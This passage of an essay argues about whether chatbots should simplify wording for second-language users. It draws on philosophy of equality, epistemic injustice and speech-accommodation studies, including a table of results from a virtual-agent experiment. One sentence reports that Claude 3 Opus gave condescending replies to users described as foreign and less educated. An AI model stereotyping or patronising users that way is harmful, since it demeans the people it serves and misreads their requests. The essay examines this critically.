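The people who would benefit from adapted answers could dispute the assumption, made so far, that the ordinary answer is the starting point and only the adapted one needs defending. "Some fees can apply" suits readers who know how lenders talk about fees. A chatbot has to use some wording, and by choosing this one, its developer has already decided whose reading habits to fit. Thaler and Sunstein make the same point about cafeterias, which have to put some food at eye level.

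In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that equality is mainly about people relating to one another as equals, not about compensating them for bad luck. She imagines a government board that sends untalented people cheques, with a letter explaining that others have little use for what they can do. The money might help, but the reason given for it is degrading. On her view, people can claim from each other whatever they need to take part in society as equals.

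Applied to chatbots, her argument supports some kinds of adaptation and counts against others. A chatbot that told the man "We show you the price because people with your level of English are easy to fool" would resemble the board's letter. It could instead show him the same price because everyone is entitled to understand an offer before accepting it. If equal respect requires that people have a fair chance to understand an offer, then telling him only that there are "some fees" is the choice that needs defending. Her reasoning doesn't support adding the pause or withholding the argument, since those would leave him with less than a fluent user gets.

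Equal understanding is a demanding standard if taken literally, because even native speakers differ greatly in what they understand about loans. A more practical test would be whether second-language users of a product can answer a few basic questions after using it, such as what they would pay and who pays the chatbot's owner.

Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes another kind of unfairness, in which people are wronged as knowers. A listener may give a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice, or people may lack the shared concepts to make sense of what has happened to them. *Pragmatic failure, epistemic injustice and epistemic vigilance* (Padilla Cruz, 2014) extends this idea to second-language speakers. When learners choose the wrong words for a situation, listeners may wrongly attribute beliefs, intentions or feelings to them and then stereotype them. Padilla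 Cruz's remedy is for listeners to become more vigilant and consider that the speaker may have meant something else.

With a chatbot, the listener is the model. Suppose the man writes, "You must say me the price." A model that allows for a learner's mistake will read this as a polite request, but one that takes it as hostility may answer curtly. Claude 3 Opus gave condescending replies to some users described as foreign and less educated, which suggests that models can stereotype users too. Padilla Cruz's argument is about how listeners should interpret learners, so it supports reading them charitably more directly than it supports changing what the model writes back. But a model that misjudges what the man meant is also unlikely to choose wording that suits him.

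### When simplified speech sounds patronising

A safeguard can meet philosophers' tests for avoiding paternalism and still annoy the people it is meant to help. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark for sycophancy, uses the phrase "paternalism trap" for answers that get the facts right but sound cold, rigid or dismissive. It tested eight widely used models in ten-turn conversations and concluded that balancing truth with warmth remains an open challenge. Coldness isn't paternalism on Dworkin's account, because it doesn't override anyone. But users can hear a low opinion of themselves in the tone, which is close to what Quong objects to.

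Some native speakers worry that adapting their English for learners is condescending. In *Communication courtesy or condescension?*, Drljača Margić (2017) surveyed 377 native English speakers, of whom 85% said they sometimes adjusted their English for non-native speakers. They most often spoke more clearly and used fewer idioms, and they seldom used grammar they considered incorrect. Many saw these adjustments as good manners, but a fifth had doubts, fearing that they might seem condescending, make the conversation worse or stop the other person from learning. The sample included unusually many linguists and no non-native speakers.

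Researchers have rarely asked non-native speakers what they think of speech adapted for them. *Investigating the Perspective of Non-Native Speakers on Foreigner-Directed Speech using Virtual Agents* (Bediako Akuffo and Lugrin, 2025) cites a review that found that only one of 3,581 studies on the subject focused on recipients. That study's 19 participants generally found simplified speech friendlier than ordinary speech. In another study, English learners listened to recordings and also rated a speaker who adjusted for them as friendlier than a casual one.

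Bediako Akuffo and Lugrin's own experiment found the opposite. In it, 124 Black people who had learned German as a later language chatted over Zoom with an animated character at an imaginary festival. The character always began in ordinary German. After the participant said a few words, it either carried on as before or switched to the way some Germans talk to foreigners, with drawn-out vowels, simplified grammar and extra gestures. The experiment also varied the character's race. Participants rated their own proficiency in German.

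| Average score | Black character, ordinary German | Black character, simplified German | White character, ordinary German | White character, simplified German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (1–5) | 4.20 | 3.95 | 4.34 | 3.39 |
| Warmth (1–5) | 4.47 | 4.22 | 4.44 | 3.98 |
| Competence (1–5) | 4.04 | 3.81 | 4.18 | 3.61 |
| Comprehension quiz (0–3) | 2.80 | 2.61 | 2.72 | 2.77 |

Participants rated the White character as less helpful, warm and competent when it simplified its German. The Black character's ratings fell by less, and its drop in helpfulness wasn't statistically reliable. Simplified speech made no reliable difference to quiz results. People with moderate or high proficiency felt they understood simplified speech less well, and the drop in perceived helpfulness grew with proficiency.

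The experiment is weaker evidence about comprehension than about feelings. The quiz had only three questions, on things like the character's favourite food, and every group averaged at least 2.6 correct answers, so simplified speech could have raised scores only slightly. The simplified German also came from recordings of nine native speakers imagining a conversation with someone who spoke very little German. Their broken grammar and stretched vowels have little in common with "Borrowing $300 for a month costs about $90", which is correct, ordinary English that a native speaker might use with a friend.

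Like an adaptive chatbot, the character in the experiment changed its speech only after hearing the participant talk, and people may have taken the switch as a judgment of their German. Bediako Akuffo and Lugrin acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the switch from that of the simplified speech. A chatbot that begins in fluent prose and turns to short sentences after the user's first mistake would send the same signal. A universal default wouldn't, because all users would get plain answers from the start, whatever their English.

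The worry about learning is also fairly easy to answer, because a chatbot can explain difficult words instead of avoiding them. One of Drljača Margić's respondents pointed out that avoiding such words may deprive listeners of something they want to learn, and others said they kept the expression and explained it. A chatbot could write "the annual percentage rate (what the loan would cost over a year)". The man then understands the price today and can recognise the term when the next lender uses it without explanation.
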